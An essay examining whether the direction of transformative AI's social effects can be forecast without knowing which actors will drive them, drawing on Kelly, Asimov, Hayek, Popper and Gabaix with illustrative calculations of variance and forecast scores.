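# Forecasting the social effects of transformative AI without predicting who will shape them

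## The claim and the background it needs

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will be able to do and how it will change people's lives. Some forecasters hold that they can predict the broad direction of such a change long before it comes, without knowing which inventors, firms or governments will bring it about. If they are right about artificial intelligence, somebody could say today whether AI will leave more or fewer people in paid work, or make governments stronger or weaker, even without knowing which company will build the systems or who will run that company.

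Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the technology magazine *Wired*, illustrated the general claim in a Smithsonian Magazine interview, *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*. He compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where nobody can predict the path of a single drop, but it will go down. He said that telephones and the internet were inevitable, but the iPhone and Twitter were not. He told Newsweek that he doesn't try to predict products or particular institutions, which he considers "completely unpredictable". He also said that a visitor to other planets would find telephone systems there too.

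Such knowledge could be very valuable. In *What Technology Wants*, a talk given on the day his book came out, Kelly (2010) asked his audience to imagine that it was 1960 and they knew only that computers would keep doubling in speed and halving in price for three decades. They would have become very rich and could have redesigned their schools and political system in time.

I think there is a gap here, though.

 

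Someone who knew in 1960 how computing power would grow would still have had to work out how cheap computers would affect wages, privacy or elections. Kelly's list of long-run directions gives little help with that. He expects technology to become more complicated, diverse, specialised, widespread and energy-dense, all of which could happen whether AI makes most people richer or poorer. The claim about society is therefore stronger than the claim about telephones, and it needs its own evidence.

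Even the claim about telephones has critics. David Nye, a historian of technology, reviewed Kelly's book in American Scientist (2011) and asked why the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas never developed the wheel if the sequence of inventions is inevitable, and how Japan could adopt the gun and then give it up for several centuries. Japan is the harder case to explain, because it already had the technology. A defender can answer that guns did come back, but a forecast that comes true several centuries late is no use to anyone who lived in between. The valley picture also assumes that the drop has already landed in a valley. If it lands on the ridge between two valleys, a gust of wind may determine which of two seas it reaches.

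### Psychohistory and the Mule

An older version of the idea appears in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which began to appear in the magazine *Astounding* in 1942. In them, people use a science called psychohistory to predict the future of a galactic empire. In an interview published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), Asimov said the idea came from physical chemistry, which he was studying at the time. Nobody can predict which way a single gas molecule will move, but the gas laws describe the whole gas very accurately, including how its pressure rises when it is squeezed into a smaller volume. Asimov supposed that the same might be true of societies if they were as large as a galactic empire, which would hold quintillions of people.

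In the stories, this leaves individuals with very little influence. A critical essay, *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, quotes a scene in which an imperial general asks what happens if he uses his free will and attacks next year, or never attacks at all. He is told that he may do whatever he wishes and will still lose. The same essay points out that the science works only if human reactions stay constant over thousands of years. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* adds that people must not know about the analysis, because if they did, their reactions would no longer be random.

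Then Asimov introduced the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions. He conquers the Foundation, the society that Hari Seldon, the inventor of psychohistory, had set up to build the next empire. Seldon's mathematics had not predicted him. In the gas analogy, a molecule jostles its neighbours, but no molecule can make all the others go left. The Mule can do something very like that to people. Once one person can push millions in the same direction, their individual quirks stop cancelling out, however many people there are.

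Rosenfelder argues in *Psychohistory* that Seldon is himself a second Mule, since one man's plan decides whether the galaxy suffers a dark age of 30,000 years. If somebody else would have invented psychohistory without Seldon, the idea that individuals don't matter would survive, but his forecasts would fail much sooner. In the stories, psychohistory can't predict a society that has psychohistorians in it. If the galaxy was ripe for the discovery, a rival would have made it a generation later, and Seldon's forecasts would have been good for about 30 years instead of 300.

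Asimov told his interviewers that he wanted the laws of history to be inexorable "for this particular story" and could easily have written another in which they were not, so he wasn't offering a theory of real history. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, takes a middle position in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*. He argues that societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that small differences grow into large ones, so precise forecasts decades ahead are impossible and "we are all 'Mules.'" Yet when a chaotic model is repeatedly disturbed at random, its path changes constantly but its overall pattern survives. In Turchin's view, individuals can hurry or delay a coming peak and make it somewhat higher or lower, but they can't prevent it.

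That is probably the most defensible form of the claim. It assumes that shocks don't change the underlying system, which might not hold for a technology that changed how the economy or the state works.

### The terms

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to or larger than that of the industrial revolution. Systems that could do most of the work people now do for pay would qualify, but a program that saves office workers an hour a week would not. A *frontier developer* is one of the few organisations, such as OpenAI, that build the most capable general AI systems. The term doesn't cover organisations that only use these systems, such as a hospital that pays to use OpenAI's models.

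A *forecast probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. If her forecasts are reliable, it should rain on about seven in ten of the many days when she gives rain a probability of 0.7. She may start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind happen. For example, if she is forecasting whether a bill will become law, she might find that 5 of the last 100 similar bills did, start at 0.05, and adjust for how this bill differs from the others.

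A *conditional forecast* states what happens if some condition holds. For example, someone can forecast that if the government requires a licence for the largest AI models, the chance of a new release this year is 0.4, without having any opinion on whether the government will require one. Forecasts about actors often take this form, such as a forecast of what will happen if a particular company is ahead.

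*Variance* measures how widely the possible values of a quantity spread around their average. It is the average of the squared distances between each value and that average, with likelier values given more weight. If unemployment next year is equally likely to be 4 or 6 per cent, the average is 5, each value is 1 away from it, and the variance is 1. If the two values are 2 and 8 per cent, the average is still 5, but each value is 3 away from it and the variance is 9.

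### A ladder of detail

The table lists four forecasts about AI and work, each more detailed than the one before. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The middle column gives the chance that the new detail is right if everything above it is right, and the last column gives the product of these chances up to that row.

| Forecast | Chance of the added detail | Chance of the whole |
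|---|---|---|
| AI will change paid work | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| It will lower the share of adults in work | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| It will do so by at least five percentage points before 2035 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| A named company will cause it | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The forecast that AI will change paid work is nearly certain to come true because almost any change, even a few new job titles, would make it true. Daily Philosophy's *Asimov’s Psychohistory* gives an example of another vague forecast, that poverty will disappear within 100 years, which nobody can check until people agree on what poverty is.

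Saying that the share of adults in work will fall adds a measure and a direction. This can be wrong, since AI might create as many jobs as it removes. It is also hard to check, because a drop in the share would not be enough to show that AI had lowered it. The share also falls when a population ages, so one would have to compare it with what it would have been without AI.

"Five points before 2035" adds a size and a date to the forecast. If 60 in every 100 adults would otherwise have had work, AI must bring that down to 55 or fewer by then. The forecast would be wrong if employment fell only three points by the end of 2034, or if it fell six points but not until 2040, even though the direction was right.

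Naming a company in a forecast adds a claim about who will cause the effect. The company might go bankrupt or fall behind. It might also do exactly what the forecaster expected but make little difference to the outcome, because a rival would have sold the same product a few months later.

In *Convergence*, a book chapter, Kelly (2010) describes a similar ladder for inventions, which he got from the inventor Danny Hillis. Perhaps 10,000 people think of using electricity for light. A tenth of them imagine how it might work, a tenth of those settle the details, a tenth of those get a device running, and one persuades the world to adopt it. Kelly concludes that somebody's lightbulb was certain to succeed, but that the chance it would be Edison's was one in 10,000. The numbers are round and illustrative, and one in 10,000 is surely too low for any forecaster who had heard of Edison, since it treats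 him as a random draw from the pool. Kelly's argument that ideas become less inevitable as they become more specific still holds without these exact numbers.

### Not knowing who, and not needing to know

People often conflate the claim that we cannot know who the actors will be with the claim that it does not matter who they are. The first is about what the forecaster knows, which better information might change. The second is true if the outcome would be the same with someone else in the actor's position, whatever the forecaster knows. Either claim can be true without the other, so all four combinations are possible.

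| | Who it is makes little difference | Who it is makes a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| **We can say in advance who it will be** | The heir to a ceremonial throne, as far as taxes and jobs are concerned | A president early in her term who must sign or veto a bill |
| **We cannot say in advance who it will be** | The inventor who wins the patent on the telephone | The country that first builds an atomic bomb |

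Both examples in the bottom row come from Kelly's chapter. He writes that there would have been telephone lines across the countryside whether Alexander Bell or Elisha Gray had won the patent. For the bomb, he reports that six isolated teams in four countries found the same formula for the critical mass of a chain reaction, so it would have been found even if any one of them had missed it. But he grants that the political destiny of the country that used it, the United States, was vastly different from that of the countries that didn't. Someone in 1940 might have foreseen the weapon without being able to foresee its effects on the world.

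Kelly usually keeps the two claims apart. He told Smithsonian Magazine that the specifics "matter to us a lot", and that whether the internet is open or closed will make a huge difference. But he went further in his 2010 talk when he discussed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace (about every 18 months in Kelly's version). He said it would probably have followed the same curve in Stalinist Russia. His main evidence is that computing power was already growing this way before anyone had noticed the trend. That counts against the theory that engineers made the law true by believing in it, but it shows very little about whether Stalin's planners would have kept paying for better chips.

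A forecaster can estimate an average effect without knowing who will lead in AI, but the average can hide how much the effect depends on who leads. Suppose that two companies are equally likely to lead, and that a forecaster expects the share of adults in work to fall by 5 percentage points on average. If it falls by 5 points whichever company leads, she doesn't need to know which one will. If it falls by 1 point under one company and by 9 under the other, the average is still a fall of 5, but the identity of the leader contributes a variance of 16. She can still predict the direction with confidence, but not the size. If it rises by 2 points under one company and falls by 12 under the other, the average is the same, but the variance is 49 and even the direction depends on who leads.

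She would publish the same average in all three cases, and she would know equally little about who will win. So it makes little sense to ask whether actors matter in general, because they may change the size of an effect but not its sign, or its date but not its size.

For transformative AI this leaves a number of questions to answer:

- What must a forecast of direction state before anyone can call it right or wrong?
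- When do the differences between actors cancel out, when does competition force different actors to do the same thing, and when does an early accident settle the result?
- How well have past forecasts of social change done, and did they fail on the direction or on the details?
- Can today's surveys and economic models afford to leave the developers out, and what happens when a published forecast changes what people do?
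- How much of the claim survives if a few frontier developers make the decisions that count?

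## What it means to foresee a direction

Asimov modelled psychohistory on the gas laws, but the economist Friedrich Hayek denied that students of society can rely on averages as physicists do. In his 1974 Nobel Memorial Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1989), he borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. A gas has unorganised complexity, so statistics about its molecules are enough to predict its behaviour, whereas a market has organised complexity, because the outcome also depends on how its parts are connected. Suppose two countries have the same number of banks, of the same sizes. If all the banks in one country have lent to the same property company, that company's bankruptcy could bring them all down, and a forecaster who knew only the averages would miss the danger.

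### Pattern predictions

To predict a particular price, an economist would need to know everything that buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances, and Hayek thought that no observer could ever gather all of this. Economists have equations that would give every price in a market if someone could fill in every blank, but Vilfredo Pareto, who helped to found this branch of economics, called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* suggests, as the most charitable reading of Hayek, that some of the information doesn't exist until people trade. The wage that a translator would accept in 2035 might be an example. She hasn't had the offer yet, so there may be nothing for a forecaster to find out.

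We can still make what Hayek called a *pattern prediction*, a forecast of the kind of order or outcome that will appear, without its particulars. He gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the winner, we would have to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment. Yet a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one this is and what the players will and won't do. If it is football, she can be confident that the match won't end 90–85. Her prediction has some content because it could turn out to be wrong.

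Hayek thought Darwin's theory of natural selection was probably the best illustration of a theory that describes a general pattern whose details nobody can ever fill in. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who understands selection may be able to predict that insects will evolve resistance to a pesticide. She could do this without knowing which mutation will protect them or in whose field it will appear.

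The pesticide forecast is that resistance will rise, which is a direction. The winner of a ball game is also a kind of direction, because it is the sign of the difference between the two scores, but Hayek listed it among the things nobody can predict. So being able to predict a pattern doesn't guarantee being able to predict a direction.

A small model of wages shows when a forecaster can get the sign without the numbers. Suppose that at an hourly wage *w*, employers want to buy *a* − *bw* hours of work and people offer *c* + *dw* hours. Both *b* and *d* are positive, so a higher wage makes employers want less work and makes people offer more. The two amounts match when

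*w* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*).

If AI only makes workers more useful, so that employers want more of their time at any given wage, *a* goes up and the wage rises. The forecaster can predict this without knowing any of the four numbers, because *b* + *d* is positive whatever they are, and Hayek valued algebra because it allows this kind of prediction.

Now suppose AI also does some of the work itself. It adds *x* hours to the work employers want done, because cheaper products sell better, and removes *y* hours by replacing people. The wage then changes by (*x* − *y*) / (*b* + *d*), so it rises only if *x* is larger than *y*. Without estimates of *x* and *y*, the forecaster can't say whether wages will rise or fall. Many questions about transformative AI are probably like this, because AI pushes the same quantity both up and down.

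Pattern predictions also depend on conditions. Hayek remarked that competition produces certain results only among a fairly large number of people, so his reasoning may not apply to a handful of frontier developers.

### Gaps in the theory

Hayek told his audience that the main difficulty was finding out the facts, not forming theories. The philosopher Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, argues that Hayek's own method implies that theories will have gaps too. He calls the shortage of facts the *data problem* and the gaps in theories the *theory problem*. Even someone with all the facts could not make a precise prediction from a theory with gaps, because the theory would leave some of those facts out. Scheall cites an essay in which Hayek wrote that one can hardly deal adequately with any social event without knowing a great deal about several disciplines. For example, an economist's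 model of AI and medical jobs might have no variable for a law that requires a human doctor to sign every prescription.

Scheall uses the word *degree* for how much a prediction rules out. A prediction of degree 0 rules out nothing, and one of degree 1 rules out every possible event except one. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction in between, and each added fact brings it closer to 1. A theory that lacks a variable predicts only part of the pattern, and one that lacks enough variables predicts nothing. Nobody can calculate these degrees in practice. Scheall says we can't tell in the abstract whether a full theory with no data rules out more than a small theory with all its data. Counting variables doesn't help, because some matter much more than others.

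Judging by the wage model, a missing variable can make a forecast wrong, not just incomplete. Suppose an economist forgets *x*, the extra work that comes from cheaper products. She will predict that wages will fall, and she will be wrong whenever *x* is larger than *y*. Missing data is easier to deal with, because she can see which numbers are missing but may not know that her theory lacks a variable.

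Scheall adds that a complete theory would include how far the parts and their connections can change before the order gives way to another. Economists have estimated their models on economies in which people do almost all the work that machines can't. If machines could do most of that work, the old relationships between wages, profits and employment might not hold.

### Can a pattern prediction be refuted?

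Hayek insisted that a prediction of a direction can be proved wrong. He believed that distorted wages and prices cause unemployment, and he said he would be proved wrong if a general increase in wages did not lead to unemployment while the money supply was constant. The obvious way to avoid that refutation is to say afterwards that the money supply wasn't really constant.

Scheall replies that every science has this problem. Someone who believes that all swans are white can dismiss a black one in Australia by claiming that the climate there makes birdwatchers see colours the wrong way round. On Scheall's reading of Hayek, a pattern prediction can be refuted as long as it rules out some event. That seems right, but the forecaster still has to decide which excuses she will accept, and if she decides after seeing the result, she can always save her theory.

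An introduction to a reprint of Hayek's essay *The theory of complex phenomena* describes a hard choice between testability and insight. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, preferred theories that a few measurements could refute. He would rather start by supposing that a planet's orbit is a circle than an ellipse, because fewer observations can refute a circle. Hayek was willing to accept theories that were harder to test if they gave a better understanding of complicated systems.

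The introduction then questions whether researchers have to choose. In chaos theory, they can turn a pattern into a number, such as the point at which a system switches from orderly to disorderly behaviour, and then check whether it switches there. Similarly, a social forecaster who thinks AI will concentrate industry can predict the share of sales that will go to the four largest firms.

### Popper's argument against predicting history

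Popper was a lifelong friend of Hayek, but he had a more radical objection to forecasting society. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked *historicism*, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which one can work out where it is going. He claimed to have refuted it by logic alone. The argument, which Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* examines, is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
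2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Denying the first premise would be odd in a discussion of AI, but some things about the future don't depend on new knowledge. No discovery can make more people turn 50 in 2060 than were born in 2010. Limits like this rule out some outcomes, but they are rarely enough to predict whether inequality will go up or down.

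Popper defended the second premise by arguing that if we could predict a future discovery, we would already have made it. Mises Wire argues that this is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. It compares him to a professor who tells his class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. Mises Wire also predicts that people will discover a great deal that nobody now foresees, but it presents this as a conjecture from experience that logic can't prove.

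Mises Wire also mentions a simpler objection but doesn't pursue it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Their prediction would have been more useful than the engineering details to someone who wanted to know how families would spend their evenings.

The details could matter more for AI. If the best systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars, only a few companies will be able to own them. If somebody finds a way to run equally good systems on a phone, almost anyone could have one. These two outcomes might have opposite effects on inequality, and someone who knows only that AI will become very capable can't tell which to expect. So the second premise is too strong as a general rule, but it is an obstacle when the direction of a social effect depends on what people discover.

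The conclusion is also ambiguous. Even if both premises are true, Mises Wire points out, Popper has shown only that we can't know all the important developments in the future. We might still know some of them, and a direction might be one. A follower of Popper could answer that an unexpected discovery might overturn any forecast. This is a good reason not to be certain, but a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.8 has already left 0.2 for surprises. She can't list the surprises and add up their chances, so she has to guess from how often similar forecasts have failed.

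### Trends and laws

Popper's distinction between trends and laws is a bigger problem for forecasts of direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that most scientific predictions are conditional, unlike prophecies. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so he saw no reason to think that anyone could prophesy revolutions.

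A trend only describes what has happened in a particular place and period, and it may stop or reverse when conditions change, whereas a law holds wherever its conditions do. In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper discusses Marx's claim that the means of production tend to accumulate, and says we should hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He complains that historicists can't imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

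Moore's law is a trend too, despite its name. It would end if customers stopped paying for faster chips. A forecaster who takes Popper's advice would write down a few ways her trend could end and check whether AI makes any of them more likely.

Popper also argued that watching one unique process doesn't help us foresee its future, just as watching a single caterpillar carefully wouldn't tell us that it will become a butterfly. This is a serious problem for forecasting the effects of transformative AI, which is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution, an event that has happened only once. Historians can get more cases by studying how machines affected wages in many separate trades, but they then have to assume that a change in the whole economy resembles the sum of many small ones.

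A forecaster can still make a conditional forecast of direction. Hayek's pattern predictions are conditional too, since he expected patterns to appear only if certain general conditions held. But a forecast can become much less certain when the condition is dropped. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.8 chance that inequality will rise if AI does most office work by 2040, and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. If she gives the condition a 0.3 chance of being met, the overall chance of a rise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. She is confident that inequality would rise if AI did most office work, but overall she thinks a rise is only a little more likely than not.

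### What a vague forecast earns

The forecast that AI will change paid work is almost sure to come true, so we would learn very little if it did. The *logarithmic score* measures how much we would learn, in bits. If an event has base rate *b* and a forecaster gives it probability *p*, she scores log₂(*p*/*b*) if it happens and log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)) if it doesn't. She scores one bit if she gave the actual result twice its base-rate probability, and zero if she repeated the base rate.

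Here are the scores for a broad claim and a narrow one:

| | Broad claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Forecast | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Score if true | 0.08 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Score if false | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| Average score if the forecast probability is correct | 0.02 bits | 0.55 bits |

The broad claim comes true much more often, but the narrow one scores about twenty times as much when it comes true. Both lose one bit when they fail. The broad claim could never have scored much, because even a forecaster who was certain of it would get only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

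Exaggerating would still lower a forecaster's score. If she believes the narrow claim has a 0.6 chance of being true but announces 0.9, her average score drops from 0.55 bits to 0.10, because she loses three bits each time the claim fails.

A forecast of direction alone also has a low maximum score. If a quantity has risen about as often as it has fallen, the base rate is 0.5, and a forecast of its direction can gain at most one bit over that base rate. One bit about the effect of AI on wages might still be very useful to a government deciding whether to expand unemployment insurance.

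All these scores work only if people can agree on whether the event happened, so "AI will transform society for the worse" can't be scored, and neither can the forecast about the end of poverty. Such vagueness is worse than breadth, because a broad claim can still be shown to be false.

### A test for forecasts of direction

Understanding Society (2009), a blog about the social sciences, gives several examples of social predictions. One is that the governor of Illinois will leave office within six months. This is easy to check, but it is about one person. Another is that Germany will be the world leader in solar energy research by 2020. This has a date but no measure of leadership. A third is that the Chinese government will act strategically to prevent independent regional labour organisations from emerging. This is close to a pattern prediction, but it has no deadline, and if no such organisation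 appeared, it would be hard to tell whether the government had prevented it.

A forecast of direction avoids these problems if it includes all of the following:

- an indicator, meaning a quantity that somebody measures and publishes
- a sign, up or down
- a period with a start and an end
- a comparison case, which shows what would have happened without the supposed cause
- a result that would refute the forecast.

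"AI will make society more unequal" has a sign but nothing else. It could be about income or wealth, and about differences within countries or between them. It also has no comparison case, so a rise in inequality caused by a tax cut would seem to confirm it. A version that meets the test might be:

> Between 2027 and 2037, the share of pre-tax income going to the richest tenth will rise more, on average, in the ten OECD countries where the most firms used AI in 2027 than in the ten where the fewest did. The forecast is wrong if the average change in the high-use group is no greater than in the low-use group.

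The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries. "Most firms" means the largest percentage of firms, so that big countries don't rank highest just because they have more firms. The forecaster must choose the groups from the 2027 figures, or she could pick countries later to suit the result. If income shares fall everywhere, she can still be right, as long as they fall less in the high-use group. A worldwide recession would affect both groups, so it wouldn't automatically count for or against AI.

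If AI made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, either could come out ahead, so a reasonable base rate is 0.5. A forecaster could give this claim a probability of 0.7 without naming any company, and she would gain about 0.49 bits if it came true and lose about 0.74 if it didn't.

The groups would differ in other ways too. Countries where many firms use AI may be richer or have different tax systems, and inequality may already have been rising faster there. Comparing each country's change with its own change over the previous decade would help, but it would not remove every difference.

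The comparison also doesn't count all the money that AI brings in. If Danish firms pay an American frontier developer, Denmark uses the AI, but much of the profit may go to shareholders in the United States. The forecast could then fail even though AI had made the world more unequal.

If transformative AI changed every economy at about the same time, there would be no low-use group left for comparison. The forecaster would have to estimate how inequality would have developed without AI, probably by extending an older trend. Popper's objection to relying on trends would then apply to that estimate as well as to her forecast.

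## Averaging: when differences between actors cancel out

Even a forecast that specifies its indicator, period and comparison case can depend heavily on who is in charge. Forecasters can quantify this dependence to help them decide when to ignore it.

### The actor share of variance

The *actor share of variance* is the fraction of the uncertainty about an outcome that would vanish, on average, if one knew who the deciding actor would be. Suppose that one of three firms will lead in AI and that each has the same chance. For each firm, the forecaster estimates the outcome she would expect if it led, and how widely the outcome could still vary. Her total variance is then a sum:

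total variance = average variance within each actor + variance between the actors' expected outcomes

The actor share is the between-actor variance divided by the total variance. The *standard deviation*, or *spread*, is the square root of a variance and has the same units as the outcome. If a change in employment has a variance of 16, its spread is 4 percentage points.

Here are two invented cases. The first uses the change in the share of adults in work, in percentage points. The second uses an index of concentrated power that runs from 0, where everyone has equal power, to 100, where one group has all of it.

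| | Employment | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome under each firm | −3, −4, −5 | 10, 20, 60 |
| Spread within each firm | 4 | 10 |
| Within-actor variance | 16 | 100 |
| Between-actor variance | 0.67 | 467 |
| Actor share | 4% | 82% |

For employment, the average of the three expected changes is −4, and the firms are 1, 0 and 1 points away from it. The between-actor variance is therefore (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and the actor share is 0.67/16.67, or about 4 per cent. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, employment still has about a one in six chance of rising. But nearly all of that uncertainty comes from factors other than the firm, such as how quickly customers start using AI.

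For concentrated power, the average is 30 and the firms are 20, 10 and 30 points away from it, so the between-actor variance is (400 + 100 + 900)/3 = 467. This is about 82 per cent of the total variance of 567.

Concentrated power is an *actor-sensitive outcome* in this example, because its expected value changes substantially with who holds the deciding position. The actor share alone doesn't always show this. If the spread within each firm were 20 instead of 10, the share would drop to 54 per cent, but the choice of firm could still move the index by 50 points. If the forecaster became certain that the third firm would lead, the share would fall to zero because she would no longer be uncertain about the actor, but the index would still depend just as much on which firm led.

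### Many small actors

Many outcomes are the sum of what thousands of people or firms do, so no single actor decides them. Suppose that 10,000 equally large firms each decide how many of their staff to replace with AI. Firms cut 5 per cent of their jobs on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so some cut a quarter and others hire. If they decide independently, the standard deviation of the overall cut is only 0.1 percentage points. A forecaster can then be almost certain that the overall cut will be close to 5 per cent without knowing what any particular firm will do.

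This works because the variances of independent quantities add. The total of *N* equal actors has *N* times the variance of one actor, and so √*N* times the spread. Dividing by *N* to get the average leaves 1/√*N* of one actor's spread, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 actors and about 45 per cent for five. With only five firms, the overall cut in the example would have a spread of about 4.5 points and could easily be zero.

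The 10,000 firms differ a great deal, but their differences cancel out because each firm is small and decides for itself. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) argues that mathematical theories of history need people to be interchangeable, the way tons of copper are. It compares people instead to used cars, each with its own history of accidents and repairs. That description of people is right, but the formula doesn't require them to be alike.

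Actors are rarely the same size, though. If five firms have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the market, each firm's decision counts in proportion to its share. The variance of the average is then *H* times the variance of one firm, where *H* is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.285

The spread is the square root of this, or 53 per cent of one firm's. Averaging the five firms reduces the spread only about as much as averaging three and a half equal firms would.

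Actors also influence each other and react to the same events. If the correlation between any two of them is *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together, the variance of the average becomes

*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*

times that of one actor. The table gives the spread of the average as a percentage of one actor's spread.

| Actors | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 |
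|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equal actors | 1% | 45% |
| Five equal actors | 45% | 60% |
| Five with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% | 53% | 65% |

Even a fairly weak correlation between actors, such as *r* = 0.2, means that averaging over 10,000 of them reduces variance no more than averaging over five independent actors. Adding more actors would hardly help, because the variance of the average can't fall below *r* times the variance of a single actor.

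Even so, the forecaster may be able to predict the average if she knows why the actors move together. Suppose firms cut more staff when interest rates are high. Their cuts will be correlated, but if she knows next year's interest rate, she can allow for its effect. The remaining differences come from each firm's own reasons, and these do average out. But if the firms cut staff because they all use the same AI system and its developer has just improved it, the common cause is one company's decision. Who runs that company may then matter, just as Asimov's Mule mattered because he influenced many people at once.

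Averaging also requires an outcome that depends on the combined actions of many actors, and some outcomes need only one. If 10,000 laboratories each have a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a dangerous virus this year, and the chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. More laboratories make a release more likely, although nobody can predict which laboratory will be responsible.

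### Firms too large to average out

A modern economy has millions of firms, and its yearly growth has a spread of around 1 per cent. If a million equal-sized firms each had a spread of 12 per cent in their yearly growth, independent of the others, their differences would almost completely cancel out, and the economy's growth would have a spread of only 0.012 per cent. Economists have therefore usually explained booms and recessions by things that affect every firm at once, such as inflation or a war.

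*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that this reasoning fails because firms are so unequal in size. American firms roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the number of firms above a given size halves when the size doubles. The second-largest firm is then about half as large as the largest, and the tenth-largest is about a tenth as large. With sizes distributed this way, the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *N* instead of 1/√*N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 10,000 firms to a million would cut the spread by 90 per cent if the firms were equal in size, but by only about a third under Zipf's law.

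To estimate how much this matters, Gabaix divided each American firm's sales by the country's GDP, squared the results, added them up and took the square root. For 2008 he got 5.3 per cent. Multiplying this by a typical large firm's spread of 12 per cent gives 0.63 per cent. When firms become more productive, they also tend to use more labour and capital, and he estimated that this multiplies the effect by about 2.6. That gives a spread of 1.7 per cent in GDP growth, about as large as the fluctuations economists want to explain.

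The effect is probably larger in other countries. The average across countries was 22 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent in the United States. According to an OECD analysis that Gabaix cites, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms can help explain why small countries and countries open to trade have more volatile economies.

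Gabaix then tested the idea on the 100 largest American firms outside energy and finance, using data from 1951 to 2008. For each firm, he calculated how much faster its sales per worker had grown than the group average. He weighted these differences by the firms' sales and added them up for each year. The totals explained roughly a third of the variation in GDP growth. The average correlation between the firms' growth rates was only about 0.02, so they weren't just following the same booms and recessions.

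One of Gabaix's examples is a ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. The company's sales fell by 31 per cent that year, and its sales per worker fell about 20 percentage points more than its industry's. Its sales had been worth almost 2.5 per cent of GDP the year before, so that 20-point gap meant a direct loss of about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Gabaix estimated that the full effect was three times as large, which would be about half of that year's shortfall in growth.

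He calls these results provisional. A recession might hit a few very large firms especially hard, and someone using his method could then mistake an effect of the recession for its cause.

Even if he is right, individual people may not matter, since General Motors might have had a strike under any chief executive. His results are also about why growth was above or below average in a particular year. Someone who predicted in 1951 that Americans would be much richer in 2008 didn't need to foresee the strike.

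Besides large size, the way industries buy from each other can prevent averaging, according to *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012). If thousands of businesses depend on the same supplier industry, its problems become theirs too. Hayek made a similar point when he warned that averages leave out how the parts of a society are connected.

### Small differences that grow

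Averaging can fail in a chaotic society, even if every actor is tiny. Turchin sees chaos in societies and attributes it to nonlinear interactions, in which effects aren't proportional to their causes. Chaos can arise even in a system without randomness or free will.

Small differences can grow quickly even under a simple rule, such as repeatedly replacing a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If two people start with numbers that differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles at each step. After about 20 steps, one person's number is almost useless for predicting the other's. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about ten steps further.

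For almost any starting number, *x* will be above 0.5 about half the time in the long run, even though an approximate starting number isn't enough to tell whether *x* will be above 0.5 at step 100. Turchin expects this sort of long-run pattern to survive whatever individuals do. But it may be of little help to a forecaster who has promised to say what employment will be in 2037, because she needs the equivalent of *x* at a particular step.

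The pattern also depends on the rule. If the 4 becomes 2.8, *x* stops jumping around and settles at about 0.64. So an actor who nudges *x* will change only the path, whereas an actor who changes the 4 will also change the pattern.

Chinggis Khan may have been an actor who changed the rule. ACOUP points out that the technology for steppe warfare had existed for at least two thousand years before his birth, and that China had often been divided during that time, yet nobody had united the whole steppe. Chinggis abolished clan distinctions and promoted people on merit. His closest rival, Jamukha, was committed to the old Mongol hierarchy and unwilling to do either, though we can't know what would have happened if he had won. Gunpowder and the Black Death both seem to have travelled west along the routes that Chinggis's conquests opened.

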